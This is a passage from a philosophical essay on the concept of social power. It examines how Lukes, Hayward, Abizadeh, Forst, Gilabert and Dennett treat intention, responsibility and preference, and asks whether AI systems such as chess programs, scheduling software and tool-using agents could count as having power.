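The investor case is the best of the three. Lukes and Haglund ask whether investors exercise power when their decisions deprive unknown people of work, or provide them with it. A fund manager might move money from one company to another for a slightly better return, after which the first company closes a factory. She intends nothing about the factory and may not know that it exists. On the broad reading of Wrong's definition, she exercises power over the workers if she foresees the closure, but not if she fails to foresee it because she skipped the page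 of a report that predicted it. On Lukes's view, she exercises power either way, because she could have read the page. Lukes's view seems right, at least if the question is how far the workers depend on her.

Lukes and Haglund also mention officials who follow an accepted procedure without foreseeing its consequences. They then extend the point to what the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu called symbolic power. People choose clothes, food and sports that suit their social position, and so keep others at a distance, though they may not be trying to distinguish themselves from anyone. This stretches the idea a long way, because a diner who orders what she likes could perhaps learn that her tastes help to maintain a hierarchy, but ordering something else would do almost nothing to change it. Lukes and Haglund doubt that Bourdieu adequately explained how the process works.

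Lukes even suggests that unintended effects can add to power. On his view, an agent who gets her way on an issue has more power if she also produces significant consequences she did not intend, and more still if she does not need to act. Taken without qualification, this would make a clumsy agent more powerful than a careful one. It would also face Morriss's counterexample of the bankrupt financier, who ruins thousands of investors along with himself.

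Lukes says that consequences which frustrate an agent's intentions may be a sign that the agent lacks power. Lukes and Haglund add that it would be odd to call something power if it worked to the overall disadvantage of the person who had it. The financier loses everything and the almsgiver loses his wallet, so neither is a good example of a powerful person. But suppose the financier had moved his own money abroad before the crash and come out rich. If he could have known what would happen to his investors, Lukes can say that he exercised power over them even though he didn't plan their ruin. Morriss would need to find something that the financier accomplished by ruining them, and Lukes's verdict is at least as natural.

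### Responsibility in place of intention

Instead of intention, Lukes requires an agent who could have acted otherwise and whom we can hold responsible for the result. He uses a distinction from the philosopher Anthony Kenny. Fire has the power to burn wood but cannot refrain from burning it, whereas human powers are typically "two-way", because a person who can do something can also choose not to. An agent in Lukes's sense must therefore make choices and be able to answer for them, which requires more than pursuing goals.

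A company can exercise power because it is made up of people. When a group exercises power, Lukes says, its members could have combined or organised to act differently. US Steel had no mind of its own, but its directors could have met and decided to support an ordinance. If the structure of the economy had determined everything they did, they would have had no power to exercise. Lukes thinks we identify who has power in order to assign responsibility for consequences. This also explains his foreseeability condition, since we hold people responsible for what they ought to have found out but not for what they had no way of knowing.

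Morriss thinks the connection between power and responsibility is much looser. He calls it "essentially negative" because people can escape responsibility by showing that they lacked power. A suspect with an alibi could not have committed the crime, and a bystander who cannot swim could not have saved the drowning man. But someone who has power is not necessarily responsible for anything. Morriss points out that we praise and blame people for what they did or failed to do, not for what they were able to do.

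Lukes replies that this does not go far enough. Many influences are at work in any society, and he says that to identify the powerful, we focus on those whom we can hold responsible for significant outcomes. His example is the shortage of decent, affordable housing in large cities. He calls the part that results from thousands of uncoordinated decisions by buyers, lenders and developers structural. But he says that landlords who discriminate have power, and so do politicians who could relieve the shortage and fail to.

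The example supports Morriss more than Lukes allows. A mayor is responsible for failing to change the zoning rules because she has the power to change them. Lukes writes as though the reverse were true, calling such people powerful because they are responsible. Responsibility may well be a reason to look for power, and may tell us whose power deserves attention first, but it does not follow that power consists in being responsible.

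### Hayward's objection and Lukes's replies

The political scientist Clarissa Hayward thinks Lukes's account of power is too narrow. In her dialogue with Lukes, she agrees that power does not require intention, but argues that people can be subject to power even if no agent is responsible for their situation. She thinks that by looking for responsible agents, he leaves out some of the most serious limits on people's freedom.

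Hayward's main evidence is the history of American housing. From the New Deal to the early 1960s, the Federal Housing Administration insured the mortgages on almost a third of new homes in the United States. Less than two per cent of the mortgages it insured went to African Americans, and it favoured racially segregated neighbourhoods. Officials were to blame for this, but the policy also gave white homeowners a financial interest in keeping their neighbourhoods as they were. By 2008 the agency no longer discriminated, but families who were simply protecting the value of their homes still produced much the same pattern of segregation. Hayward concludes that social arrangements can be a source of power in their own right when they limit some people far more than others and people could change them.

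The dialogue's title, *Nobody to Shoot?*, comes from a scene in John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath*. A tenant farmer wants to shoot whoever is responsible for knocking down his house. The tractor driver says his orders come from the bank, and the bank's orders come from the East. Hayward thinks the farmer is subject to power even if the chain of orders never leads to a culprit.

Lukes replies that critics can study and change unjust arrangements without calling them powerful, so nothing is lost by reserving the word for agents. He adds that Hayward's own remedy depends on agents using power, because it requires people to act together to change the rules. His most interesting reply is that talk of structures gives powerful people an excuse. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, Pentagon officials explained their slow response by pointing to constitutional limits on sending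 troops into a state. Meanwhile, a sheriff in Michigan ignored his governor's request to wait for the proper paperwork and sent food, water and a rescue team. The sheriff's legal position differed from the Pentagon's, but the contrast suggests that some of the officials had more choice than they claimed.

Lukes also widens his idea of responsibility beyond the moral kind, which involves praise and blame, to include legal, political and historical kinds. An official can be politically responsible for solving a problem she did nothing to cause, because solving it is part of her job. This brings him closer to Hayward, who thinks everyone who contributes to an unjust arrangement shares a political responsibility to change it.

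On Hayward's account, a program that screens job applicants could be part of a source of power, like a zoning rule. The program limits what applicants can do, much as the rule limits where they can live, and it can do so even if nobody involved is to blame. But the structures she has in mind are human actions that people have turned into rules and institutions. Her account therefore does not imply that the program is an agent with power of its own, any more than it implies that a zoning rule is one.

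### Lukes on machines and algorithms

Lukes's account can help someone harmed by an AI system. By Wrong's standard, perhaps nobody exercised power when the hospital algorithm passed over Black patients. Lukes would ask whether anyone could have found out that it underestimated their needs. The hospitals, or the firm that supplied the algorithm, could probably have checked whether Black and white patients with the same score were equally ill. If so, they were in the same position as the drug company, and they exercised power over the Black patients whether or not they knew it. But this attributes power only to people and organisations, not to the algorithm.

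Lukes has since made clear that he would not attribute social power to AI. In a preface he wrote in 2025, published in the magazine Circus Bazaar, he mostly declines to discuss AI because he thinks it is too early for confident claims. He observes only that AI empowers people who have the expertise to use it over people who don't. But he adds that we attribute social power to agents and not to impersonal structures or forces, "or, for that matter, to machines or algorithms", and concludes that we are interested in the power of humans.

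Dropping the intention condition is therefore not enough to show that AI systems can have social power. Lukes also appeals to agency, independent moral judgement and accountability, and an AI system might lack any of these. They are separate grounds, since a system could be an agent without being accountable to anyone, and could make competent plans without having any moral views.

Lukes relies on Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) for the claim that AI systems are not agents. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* argues that large models, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, are ways for people to use information that other people have gathered. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters the model has summarised. Intelligent agents, by contrast, perceive and act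 on a changing world, build new models of it, revise these as evidence comes in, and set themselves new goals. The paper claims that large models have no conception of truth and falsity and "simply sample and generate text and images".

Two of its authors, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, defended the thesis again in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*. They call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making, and they say that existing AI, like markets and bureaucracies, lacks anything one could reasonably describe as intentionality. They also argue that a language model does not optimise anything when it runs, although an optimisation process adjusts its parameters during training. They add that models tend to become less coherent when they reason at length.

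The comparison with older social technologies does not establish as much as Lukes needs. Farrell and colleagues list bureaucracies among these technologies, and Lukes accepts that states and institutions have power. He could answer that a bureaucracy has human members who could have acted differently, while a model has none. That is a fair distinction, but it comes from Lukes's own theory, and classifying something as a social technology does not show whether it has power.

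The list of what agents can do is a better test, and AI agents in late 2026 pass much of it. In these systems, a program runs a model repeatedly, lets it use tools, and feeds the results back to it. An agent asked to repair software reads the code, guesses where the fault is, and runs a test. If the test fails, it drops that guess and tries another. Agents often finish such tasks when they would take a skilled person a day or more, which would be hard without a fairly steady goal. The agent is acting on an environment, even if that environment consists of files, and revising its picture of it in light of evidence.

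The claim about truth and falsity has also become harder to defend. AI systems have proved long-open mathematical theorems, partly by submitting their work to a program that accepts only valid proofs. A system that drops a line of argument because the program rejects it is responding to whether the argument is correct. One can deny that it has a *conception* of truth, if that requires a richer kind of understanding, but it does more than sample likely sentences.

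Originality is weaker evidence of agency than it may appear. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) discusses the thesis of Farrell and colleagues alongside research on machines that produce new strategies and scientific results. Its example is "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played after learning from games against itself. AlphaGo estimated a one in ten thousand chance that a human would have chosen the move. This is a good reason to doubt that AI can only rearrange what people have already done. But natural selection produces new designs without being an agent, and markets produce prices that nobody thought of.

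Current agents fit the description least well when it comes to setting new goals. They often set themselves subordinate goals, such as finding a missing file, but their main task usually comes from a user. That may not matter much for power, since employees usually get their main tasks from someone else too. Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why a machine could not have these capacities one day, and they contrast large models with "more agentive systems", which in 2025 they thought were still very far from human abilities. Their argument was strongest against a chatbot that answers one question at a time. It is much less convincing as a reason to deny that any AI system is now an agent, although it still applies to simple scoring programs, which do not investigate anything.

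Lukes's test for the drug company separates these systems in a similar way. A scheduling program that moves a shift to eight o'clock cannot find out how this will affect the parents on the staff. An agent that can read their records and send messages could check the records or ask the parents before changing the rota. If it could also have left the shift alone, it comes close to meeting Lukes's conditions, apart from responsibility. Whether this is the kind of choice Lukes had in mind depends on whether playing the role of a chooser is enough to make something a chooser. The same question arises for much simpler machines.

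In the Circus Bazaar preface, Lukes says that all AI models lack a capacity special to humans, the ability to stand back from the customs around them and distinguish what is moral from what is merely conventional. A child may know, for example, that hitting someone would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that wearing pyjamas to school would be fine if the teacher did. Language models can readily explain this distinction, but Lukes could reply that they are repeating the judgements of the people who wrote their training data and lack independent judgement.

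Even if he is right about that, it would not follow that AI systems lack power, because people can have power without this capacity. Imagine a king who sees every wrong, even murder, as only a breach of court etiquette. His blindness would not reduce his power, and it would give his subjects more reason to fear him. It might affect how much we could blame him.

When Lukes ties power to accountability, he must mean that the powerful are the kind of thing that can properly be held to account, whether or not anyone manages to do so. He cannot mean that somebody must be in a position to hold them to account, since a dictator whom no court can try has more power than a president whom the courts restrain. Adults can properly be held to account, and so can companies, because the law and their own members can make them answer for what they do. Current AI systems probably cannot. Nobody knows what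 it would be to punish one, and it is unclear whether one could accept blame or only write an apology.

But this too looks like a condition for blame. Suppose the king goes mad and no longer understands what he is doing to people, while his soldiers still carry out his orders. He can no longer be blamed for an execution, but he can still have someone executed or spared by saying so. Lukes could answer that the power has passed to the soldiers, who are sane and could refuse. They certainly have some power, but it would be strange to tell a prisoner whose life depends on the king's next order that the king no longer has any power over him.

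Lukes has a principled reason for resisting this conclusion, because he thinks we look for power to find out who is responsible. If nobody could hold AI systems responsible for anything, he would see little point in saying that they had power. He might also worry that companies would blame their software as the Pentagon blamed the Constitution. That danger is real, but it does not show that AI systems lack power. A general has power over his troops even though the president who appointed him is responsible too. Similarly, saying that an AI agent has power need not excuse the company that gave it access to the payroll.

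Lukes also accepts Morriss's practical use of the concept of power, which does not depend on responsibility. The prisoner needs to know what the king can do to him whether or not the king is sane. Lukes would still have a reason for his other conditions if he gave up the link between power and responsibility. An agent that could not have acted otherwise, or could not have learned what its action would do, lacks control over the outcome as well as responsibility for it.

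In the preface, Lukes also mentions in passing that we assume the power of the powerful advances their interests. Lukes and Haglund had already qualified this. A judge who sentences a defendant has power because of the rules that define her office, and her own wants are supposed to be irrelevant to the sentence. Even so, they thought that power usually serves those who have it. US Steel fits this pattern because it saved money as long as Gary did nothing about its smoke, whatever its directors intended. It is much less clear what an AI agent would gain from getting its way, or whether any outcome could be welcome to it.

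## The indifferent tyrant: favouring an outcome without intending it

Abizadeh imagines a devout tyrant who cares only about carrying out his religious adviser's directives. He is indifferent to his subjects and gives no thought to how his rule affects them, although their well-being depends entirely on what he does. Suppose the adviser tells him to close the harbours for a forty-day fast. He gives the order, the grain ships turn back, and by the fifth week people in the capital are starving. The tyrant intended to close the harbours but not to cause hunger, and he would not have minded if everyone had eaten well.

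If exercising power means producing intended effects, the tyrant exercised it over the harbours but not over the people who starved. The broad reading of Wrong's definition also counts foreseen by-products, but it gives the same result, because the tyrant never thought about bread and so did not foresee the starvation. Lukes would disagree, since the tyrant could easily have found out what closing the harbours would do.

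A strict intentionalist can accept that the tyrant has power over his subjects whether or not he ever means to use it, just as the pharmacist has the power to poison half a town. The awkward result is about the exercise of power. If a second tyrant closes the harbours out of spite, to make people go hungry, the intentionalist has to say that he exercised power over the hungry and the devout tyrant did not. The spiteful tyrant is probably the worse man, but it is hard to see how he exercised more power.

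The adviser has power over the tyrant, and one could say that he, not the tyrant, has the real power. But he may be no more interested in bread than the tyrant is, and the soldiers at the harbour take their orders from the tyrant.

### White's favourable attitude

Half a century before Abizadeh, White (1971), in *Power and Intention*, proposed a weaker condition than intention. White agreed with the intentionalists that an agent's state of mind matters to whether she exercises power, but thought that much of the debate about intention overrated how "ratiocinative", or worked out by reasoning, human behaviour is. Someone planning a burglary settles on an aim and then chooses the means, but a head teacher who has run a school for twenty years does much of it by habit. When she walks down a noisy corridor, the children fall silent. She is glad of the silence, though she may only have been trying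 to get to lunch.

Abizadeh develops one of White's own examples, a prime minister who faces so much uncertainty that she cannot reliably guess what any of her options will lead to. She therefore intends no particular result beyond the act itself, yet it would be absurd to conclude that her office gives her no power to bring results about. An intentionalist might reply that she has a general intention to advance her plans. Often she will, but she may instead be applying a rule of thumb without reflection, or following the correct procedure because she thinks it is her duty. If the results happen to suit her plans, they do not fulfil any intention she had when she acted.

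White concluded that a person who exercises power must normally have a "favorable attitude" to the effects. This deliberately general term could cover wanting an outcome, preferring it to the alternatives or being content to see it happen. A person can have any of these attitudes without intending the outcome. White accepted that such a general condition makes a precise analysis of power impossible.

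This vagueness is a problem. Suppose the shop manager is fond of the baker by the bus stop and is delighted to hear about his new assistant. Her delight does not show that she exercised power in creating the job. Her favourable attitude has to be connected with what she did, and Abizadeh tries to specify the connection.

### Three tests

For Abizadeh, an agent's power is at its core the capacity to obtain what she might want. His welcome test applies this idea in two ways. One is to check, after the fact, whether the agent favoured the outcome. The robbed almsgiver fails this version, and so does a would-be leader who orders people to march and hears them shout their refusal, since she caused the shouting but did not want it.

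Applied before the fact, the test is whether the outcome would come about if the agent were to favour it. This version concerns who has power, and an agent can pass it without currently favouring anything. John Stuart Mill deplored the power that Victorian law gave him over his wife, but he still had it, because the law would have let him get his way if he had wanted to. He could not give it up without a change in the law.

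The intentional action test requires the outcome to result from something the agent does intentionally, even if the action isn't aimed at that outcome. The tyrant closes the harbours on purpose and the shop manager changes the shift on purpose, so both pass. Abizadeh requires this test only for what he calls agential power, the kind that people exercise by acting.

Agential power must also pass the linkage test, which requires the agent's favouring of the outcome to help explain the intention with which she acted. The manager fails this test because her fondness for the baker had nothing to do with her decision about the shift. Someone who intends an outcome passes easily, but Abizadeh also makes the more controversial claim that someone can pass without intending it.

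In Abizadeh's first example, which comes from the world of Roman comedy, a household god has arranged things so that whenever a master tries to treat his slave badly he ends up treating her well, and vice versa. The master discovers this, and from then on, when he would prefer to treat her badly, he tries to treat her well. Abizadeh says that the master then prefers the bad treatment but does not intend it. This is doubtful, because someone who knows how a mechanism works and uses it to get a result surely intends that result, however roundabout the mechanism is.

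A second example is more convincing. A film mogul uses his control over actresses' careers to coerce them into sex. Women in the industry come to fear him, and as a result people on his sets defer to his artistic judgement. Years later he is imprisoned for his crimes. He intended neither outcome, but he had a preference for a subservient set and none for prison. Abizadeh concludes that the mogul exercised power in bringing about the deference but merely caused his own imprisonment.

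The deference passes the linkage test indirectly. The mogul's liking for subservience on set was one instance of a more general preference for subordinating women, which helps to explain the assaults, even though he did not commit them to win arguments about lighting. A strict intentionalist would have to treat the deference and the prison sentence alike, as unintended results of the same crimes. Abizadeh's treatment is better because it distinguishes them by whether they gave the mogul what he wanted, as the fear on the mogul's sets did and the prison sentence did not.

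The indirect link also brings back the vagueness that White accepted. Almost any two things a person likes fall under some more general preference. If the mogul's general preference were for getting his own way, it would explain nearly everything he did and cover nearly every result that pleased him. Abizadeh needs to limit how general the preference can be, and "subordinating women" seems right for this case mainly because it is specific.

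### Whether the tyrant favours what he does

The mogul liked the deference, but the tyrant has no feelings about the hunger, so Abizadeh needs another way to count him as exercising power over it. He returns to the prime minister and supposes that she is indifferent between all the possible results of her decision. She may still favour being the one whose power produces the result, whatever it is. She then favours a package made up of her action, its consequences, and the fact that her power brought them about. If this attitude helps explain why she acts as she does, she has exercised power over everything in the package, including parts she would rather do without.

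Abizadeh applies this to a lieutenant whose subordinates adopt his opinions. The lieutenant regrets their conformity because he would like to hear other views, but he favours having power over his men, and the conformity comes with that power. Abizadeh also applies the idea to industrial "disrupters" who want to meddle and see what happens. The disrupters fit very well, since their only aim is to make things happen.

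The tyrant fits less well. His sole objective is to obey his adviser. He presumably wants his orders to be effective, because an open harbour would mean that he had disobeyed, but that is only a wish to control the harbour. To include the hunger in the package, Abizadeh has to assume that the tyrant also favours being the one who produces the further results, and a man who never thinks about those results has no obvious reason to care who produces them. Adding that wish makes him a more ordinary despot who enjoys ruling. Without it, he seems to fail the linkage test for the hunger, and Abizadeh has to accept the strict intentionalist's verdict.

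The package also needs a limit on which consequences it includes. The shop manager may well favour running her shop effectively and accept whatever comes of it, including the baker's new assistant. If that is enough, she exercised power over the baker after all. The natural limit is what an agent could have foreseen, and Abizadeh himself describes well-off people who exercise power when their actions "foreseeably" keep others poor. Any ruler can work out what happens to a port city when the grain ships stop, whereas few shop managers would think of the bakery. This limit gives the right answer in both cases, but the answers then depend largely on what the agent could have known, which is Lukes's condition, and only slightly on what the agent favours.

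### Power without acting

The mafia godfather has the opposite problem, because the police officer's death serves his objectives but fails the intentional action test. Abizadeh says that the godfather *elicited* the death, and calls this passive kind of power elicitory. Elicitory power has to pass only the welcome test, but in both versions. The outcome must suit the agent, and outcomes of that kind must generally vary with what the agent prefers.

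The godfather has that variation, but Mexico, which is merely lucky, does not. Abizadeh uses the same distinction to sort smaller benefits. If a neighbour happens to splash water on your dry garden, you benefit, but you have elicited that benefit only if her behaviour tracks your wishes, for instance because she wants your favour. Even a regular benefit may not be elicited. An old water system that needs no maintenance gives you clean water whenever you want it, but you don't elicit the water, because the tap would still supply it if you came to prefer kombucha.

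A sceptic could say that the godfather's power still rests on action, because his henchmen fear what he would do if they failed him. Abizadeh concedes that the godfather is exercising agential power if he has a standing intention to punish failure and holds back only because no one has failed him. But he may never have considered what he would do. His reputation may come from violence he committed long ago, and having acted in the past is different from acting now. The henchmen would also serve him just as well if they merely believed that he would take revenge.

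Abizadeh then removes the threat altogether. In one variation the godfather is a figurehead who cannot punish anyone, and his men know it. They follow his preferences because rival gangs would destroy them if they did not act together, and following his wishes is a convenient way to coordinate. In another he is old and bedridden, his rivals are dead, and his men have served him for so long that they cannot imagine doing anything else. What happens in the city still depends on what he wants. It would be odd to say that he lost his power when his men stopped fearing him and began to serve him out of devotion.

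Elicitory power can also come from a position in society, in which case Abizadeh calls it structural. He imagines a society where people are attentive to the wishes of anyone with light skin. A darker-skinned man buys skin-lightening cream to get the same treatment, and succeeds. The man has exercised power, since he acted intentionally and got what he wanted. But he was only imitating an advantage that light-skinned people have without doing anything. Abizadeh thinks that if the man exercised power to get this treatment, light-skinned people have power too.

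Abizadeh goes too far, however, with the case of a small business owner who cannot leave the area because of his family. The government keeps company taxes low because it fears that hundreds of other owners will leave. This owner's preferences have no effect on the tax rate, but Abizadeh still credits him with power because his wishes match those of the other owners. If they all came to want higher taxes to pay for better schools, the government would raise taxes, and he would again get what he wanted.

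But if the owner alone changed his mind, the tax rate would stay the same. Abizadeh tests the water system the same way, by imagining that one person develops a taste for kombucha while everyone else still wants water. By this test, the owner has no power over taxes and simply benefits from the power of others. Abizadeh can reply that the owner and these others don't want the same thing by coincidence, but because they have similar positions in the economy. That shows that the owner's luck is systematic, in Dowding's sense.

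### Forst's intentions and Gilabert's voluntary control

The philosopher Rainer Forst (2013), in *Noumenal Power*, keeps intention in the definition. "Noumenal" here means existing in thought. Forst defines power as the capacity to influence other people's reasons so that they think or act as they otherwise would not. The effect must correspond to the agent's intentions and be "not just a side effect". He classes side effects as mere influence. The reasons need not be good ones. A robber who points a gun at someone gives her a reason to hand over her purse. But if he handcuffs her and carries her away, he is using force rather than exercising power, because she is no longer acting.

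This explains very well what happens at the harbour. The soldiers and the ships' captains accept the tyrant's order as a reason, each for his own motives, and they do what he intended. If they stopped accepting it, he would have no power over them. Forst's definition also excludes the swerving pedestrians. It does much worse with the people in the capital. They are hungry because there is no bread, and the tyrant did not set out to change what they think or do. On Forst's definition, he exercised power over the captains, and the starvation was a side effect.

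Lukes objected that officials often secure compliance "without having to lift a finger". Forst (2018) replied in *Noumenal power revisited* that an official who knows people will defer to his status, and relies on it, exercises power even if he does nothing in particular. On Forst's view, an official who is unaware that people are deferring to him has power, and it has effects, but he is not exercising it. Forst added that an effect the official "knowingly accepted" counts in the same way as one he intended.

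That addition brings him much closer to White. The head teacher knows that silence follows her down the corridor and is content with this, so she exercises power there without planning anything. A godfather who likes to be kept in the dark so that he can deny everything has knowingly accepted the arrangement, even if he knows nothing about the murdered officer. The remaining disagreement with Abizadeh is partly about words, since Abizadeh also reserves "exercise" for power that works through intentional action, and says that the godfather "wields" power instead. But knowing acceptance is still stricter than favouring in one respect. On Forst's view, a bedridden godfather who has not noticed that his men still serve him produces only effects of power, whereas Abizadeh says that he wields power.

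The philosopher Pablo Gilabert thinks Forst's definition is too narrow for another reason. In *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, he points out that a threat to kill someone works only if she believes the person making it can kill. That ability looks like power in its own right, and dictators sometimes acquire weapons because they want their opponents dead, whatever effect this has on anyone's reasoning. Gilabert's own condition for power is voluntary control over whether an outcome occurs, so it covers a death or a felled tree as well as a change in someone's mind.

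This definition explains the tyrant's power over the hungry most simply. He can determine whether they eat, because he could reopen the harbours tomorrow, and we don't have to read a favourable attitude into his indifference. But the definition concerns what he is able to do, and leaves open whether this famine was an *exercise* of his power. Gilabert treats the unintended effects of power separately from its intended outcomes.

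The idea of voluntary control is less helpful where nobody makes a choice. Abizadeh describes a prophet so charismatic that her admirers fulfil her wishes before she is conscious of them, so she can hardly be determining the result voluntarily. Gilabert allows that the choices and intentions behind power may be unconscious. That might cover some cases like hers, but not the people whose light skin gets them good treatment, since they do not choose it even unconsciously. Gilabert could say that they are privileged but have no power in this respect. But then the man with the cream had to exercise power to get the same treatment that they receive without any power.

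Voluntary control is the better condition for the tyrant, because it makes his power depend on what he could do to his subjects rather than on a doubtful claim about what he favours. It is more natural to judge the godfather's power by whether events follow his preferences.

### What favouring requires of an AI system

An AI system that carries out instructions looks a little like the devout tyrant. Suppose a ministry sends a benefits office new criteria, and a program applies them, stopping payments to everyone who doesn't meet them. Neither the program nor the tyrant aims at anyone's hardship, but the tyrant wants to obey. If the program does not want even that, it favours no outcome, and so it still lacks power on a definition that requires favouring an outcome rather than intending it.

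Abizadeh's account is even more demanding, because it covers only intentional agents. He describes their intentional states as subjective mental states with representational content, meaning that they are about something, as a wish for rain is about rain. He sets aside the causal powers of things in general and the power of social structures. So although he relaxes the requirement that agents intend the outcome, he still requires them to be capable of intending something. If AI systems cannot have intentions, they have no power on his account, not even the passive kind.

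Passive power does not obviously require the ability to act intentionally. Parents get up at three in the morning because their newborn is hungry, and what they do varies with what the baby wants. A newborn probably cannot form intentions, so Abizadeh would have to deny that it has elicitory power over its parents. Yet it passes the welcome test about as well as the bedridden godfather does. If preferences are enough for the godfather, who does nothing, Abizadeh needs a further argument that the holder of passive power must also be able to act intentionally. Without one, an AI system with preferences but no intentions would be a candidate for power too.

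It would still need the preferences, which Abizadeh understands as all-things-considered rankings of outcomes that respond to reasons. Someone who prefers vanilla sorbet to chocolate on taste alone may change her preference when she learns of a good reason to avoid vanilla. The shop's scheduling program also ranks outcomes, since it scores rotas by the wage bill, but nobody could give it a reason to rank them differently. An agent built on a language model might take the cost of childcare into account and propose a later start. Experiments could help settle whether such models have preferences stable enough to count.

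The word "subjective" may suggest that preferences also require consciousness. The prophet is evidence that a particular preference need not be conscious, because her admirers serve wishes she is not yet conscious of, and Abizadeh counts these among her preferences. It does not follow that something that was never conscious of anything could have preferences.

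## The chess computer: whether a system treated as having goals has intentions

Suppose a woman playing chess against a computer leaves a knight where the computer's rook can take it, planning to trap the rook and win it a few moves later. In *Intentional Systems*, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) described three ways, or "stances", she could use to predict what the computer will do. In one of them, she treats it as having beliefs and desires. If a machine that people can predict in this way really has beliefs and desires, it is much harder to argue that AI systems intend nothing.

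From the physical stance, she would predict the computer's move from the state of its circuits and the laws of physics. This would work in principle, but she would have to trace the current through a vast number of transistors, which nobody could do during a game. The physical stance is more useful when something goes wrong. For example, anyone can predict that the computer will not make a move if it is unplugged.

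From the design stance, she would ignore the circuits and work out what the program does when it runs properly. Suppose it looks several moves ahead, counts three points for a knight and five for a rook, and picks the move that leaves it with the best score if both sides play well. Taking the knight gains three points and then loses five, a net loss of two. A quiet pawn move leaves the score at zero, so the program will move the pawn.

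From the intentional stance, she treats the computer as a rational player that wants to win, knows where the pieces are, and can see that taking the knight would mean losing the rook. She therefore predicts that it will leave the knight alone. This is by far the easiest of the three predictions, and she can make it without reading the program. But it will be wrong if the program looks only two moves ahead and so misses the trap. Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent's best hope of predicting their moves was to ask what a good player would do.

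The word "intentional" in Dennett's "intentional stance" comes from "intentionality", the philosophical term for the way mental states are about things. Dennett explicitly distinguishes this from intending to do something. The success of the stance might therefore show that the computer has beliefs and desires without showing that it has intentions.

### Whether the computer really has beliefs

In 1971 Dennett claimed only that we can explain and predict the chess computer's moves by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and that the predictions are the same whether we call these "beliefs" or something else. Dennett (1981) went much further in *True Believers*, arguing that being reliably predictable from the intentional stance is "all there is to being a true believer". On this view, there is no further question about whether the computer *really* wants to win.

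The obvious reply is that such talk is merely useful. Dennett himself reports that an electrician, explaining how to protect a water pump, told him that lightning wants to find the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one. The advice was sound, but nobody concludes that lightning has wishes. The stance even works for a lectern. If we suppose that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, we correctly predict that it will not move.

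Dennett answers that we learn nothing new by ascribing beliefs to the lectern, whereas the intentional stance often lets us make predictions about people, animals and computers that we could not practically make without it. He considers an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick that this might only reflect our own limitations. Nozick imagined Martians so intelligent that they could predict everything we do from physics alone. They would not need to ascribe beliefs to us, just as an engineer does not need to ascribe them to a thermostat.

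Dennett thinks these Martians could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he phones in an order for 500 shares and still miss something. Unless they also saw him as ordering shares, they would not notice that countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would have had the same effect on the market. Likewise, thousands of different chess programs running on different machines would leave the knight alone. The machines' circuits may have little in common, but the programs all share the goal of winning, and taking the knight would lose a rook.

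The philosopher Christian List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, makes a related reply to people who say that an AI system is "really" just an algorithm. A committee member's raised arm can be explained by nerves and muscles, but it can still be true that she raised it because she intended to vote yes. Likewise, a correct description of a program's code need not conflict with a correct description of its goals.

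These arguments show that the patterns are real, but they give less support to the claim that fitting such a pattern is all there is to having a belief. Chess programs often use endgame tables, which list the best move for every position with only a few pieces left. Someone playing against such a table can predict its moves very well by assuming that it wants to win, yet the table only stores answers that another program worked out earlier.

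Dennett could reply that this trick works only on a small scale. The number of positions grows so fast as pieces are added that nobody could store a table covering the whole game. He makes a similar point about brains, which could not cope with the world without an efficient way of representing it. So a system that is predictable across a wide range of situations very probably does some kind of complicated internal processing. But if we are reassured by that processing, perhaps the definition should include it.

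### If a thermostat has goals, does it have power?

Dennett also applies the intentional stance to thermostats, with some amusement. In this view, a thermostat turns off the boiler when it believes the room is warm enough. If this belief is real and the thermostat's desire for a warm room counts as an intention, then the thermostat has power under Russell's definition of power as the production of intended effects.

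This may not sound so bad, because Russell's definition covers power over dead matter, and the thermostat would have power only over the air in the room. Suppose someone sets an office thermostat to seventeen degrees, and the staff put on their coats because they are cold. Even if we grant the thermostat a goal, it aims only at a temperature, so the staff's response is a side effect and the thermostat has no social power.

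Traffic lights are a harder case. Some have sensors in the road and keep the queue on a side street short by stopping drivers on the main road. These lights control the drivers' behaviour. If predictability from the intentional stance were enough, the lights would have social power over the drivers. It is much more natural to attribute the power to the authority that installed them.

Dennett would say that a thermostat differs from a person in degree, with "no magic moment" at which real representation begins. He points out that the same simple device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were attached to a different sensor and switch, so its states are hardly beliefs about heat. But suppose engineers give it an eye that recognises shivering people, enough geography to know that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable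 dealer. The more they add, the fewer other jobs the device could do, and the more natural it becomes to say that its beliefs are about heating this particular room.

The size of a device's effects has little to do with how sophisticated it is. The traffic lights at the only bridge into a city can hold up a hundred thousand people with the same simple mechanism as the lights in a village. So even if having a mind is a matter of degree, and a thermostat has a tiny mind, it doesn't follow that the thermostat has a tiny amount of power. A theory of power needs a criterion for which things can have any power at all before it compares how much they have.

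Jonathan Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a threshold that would help. His "unity condition" allows us to explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only if this brings together episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. He imagines a sea creature that waves its tentacles and draws them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. The same stimulus always produces the same response, so we don't need to say that the creature wants food. An animal that stalks, digs, waits or steals, depending on the circumstances, meets the condition, because these movements have nothing in common except that each is a likely way of getting food.

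Bennett thinks his condition would save Dennett from "skidding down to where the thermostats are". It probably also excludes the traffic lights, which respond to a full sensor by changing colour. The chess program easily meets the condition. It captures in one position and retreats in another, and no simple description of the board covers the cases in which it does each, so one has to mention that the move helps it to win.

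The condition also draws a useful distinction for a theory of power. A system that satisfies it will look for another way when someone blocks the first, as the dishonest bookkeeper would and the flood would not. Bennett says the condition has nothing to do with the difference between animals and artefacts. Some cases are borderline. For example, a control system that reroutes traffic across a whole city, changes speed limits and sends messages to drivers' phones might satisfy the condition.

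### Looking inside the machine

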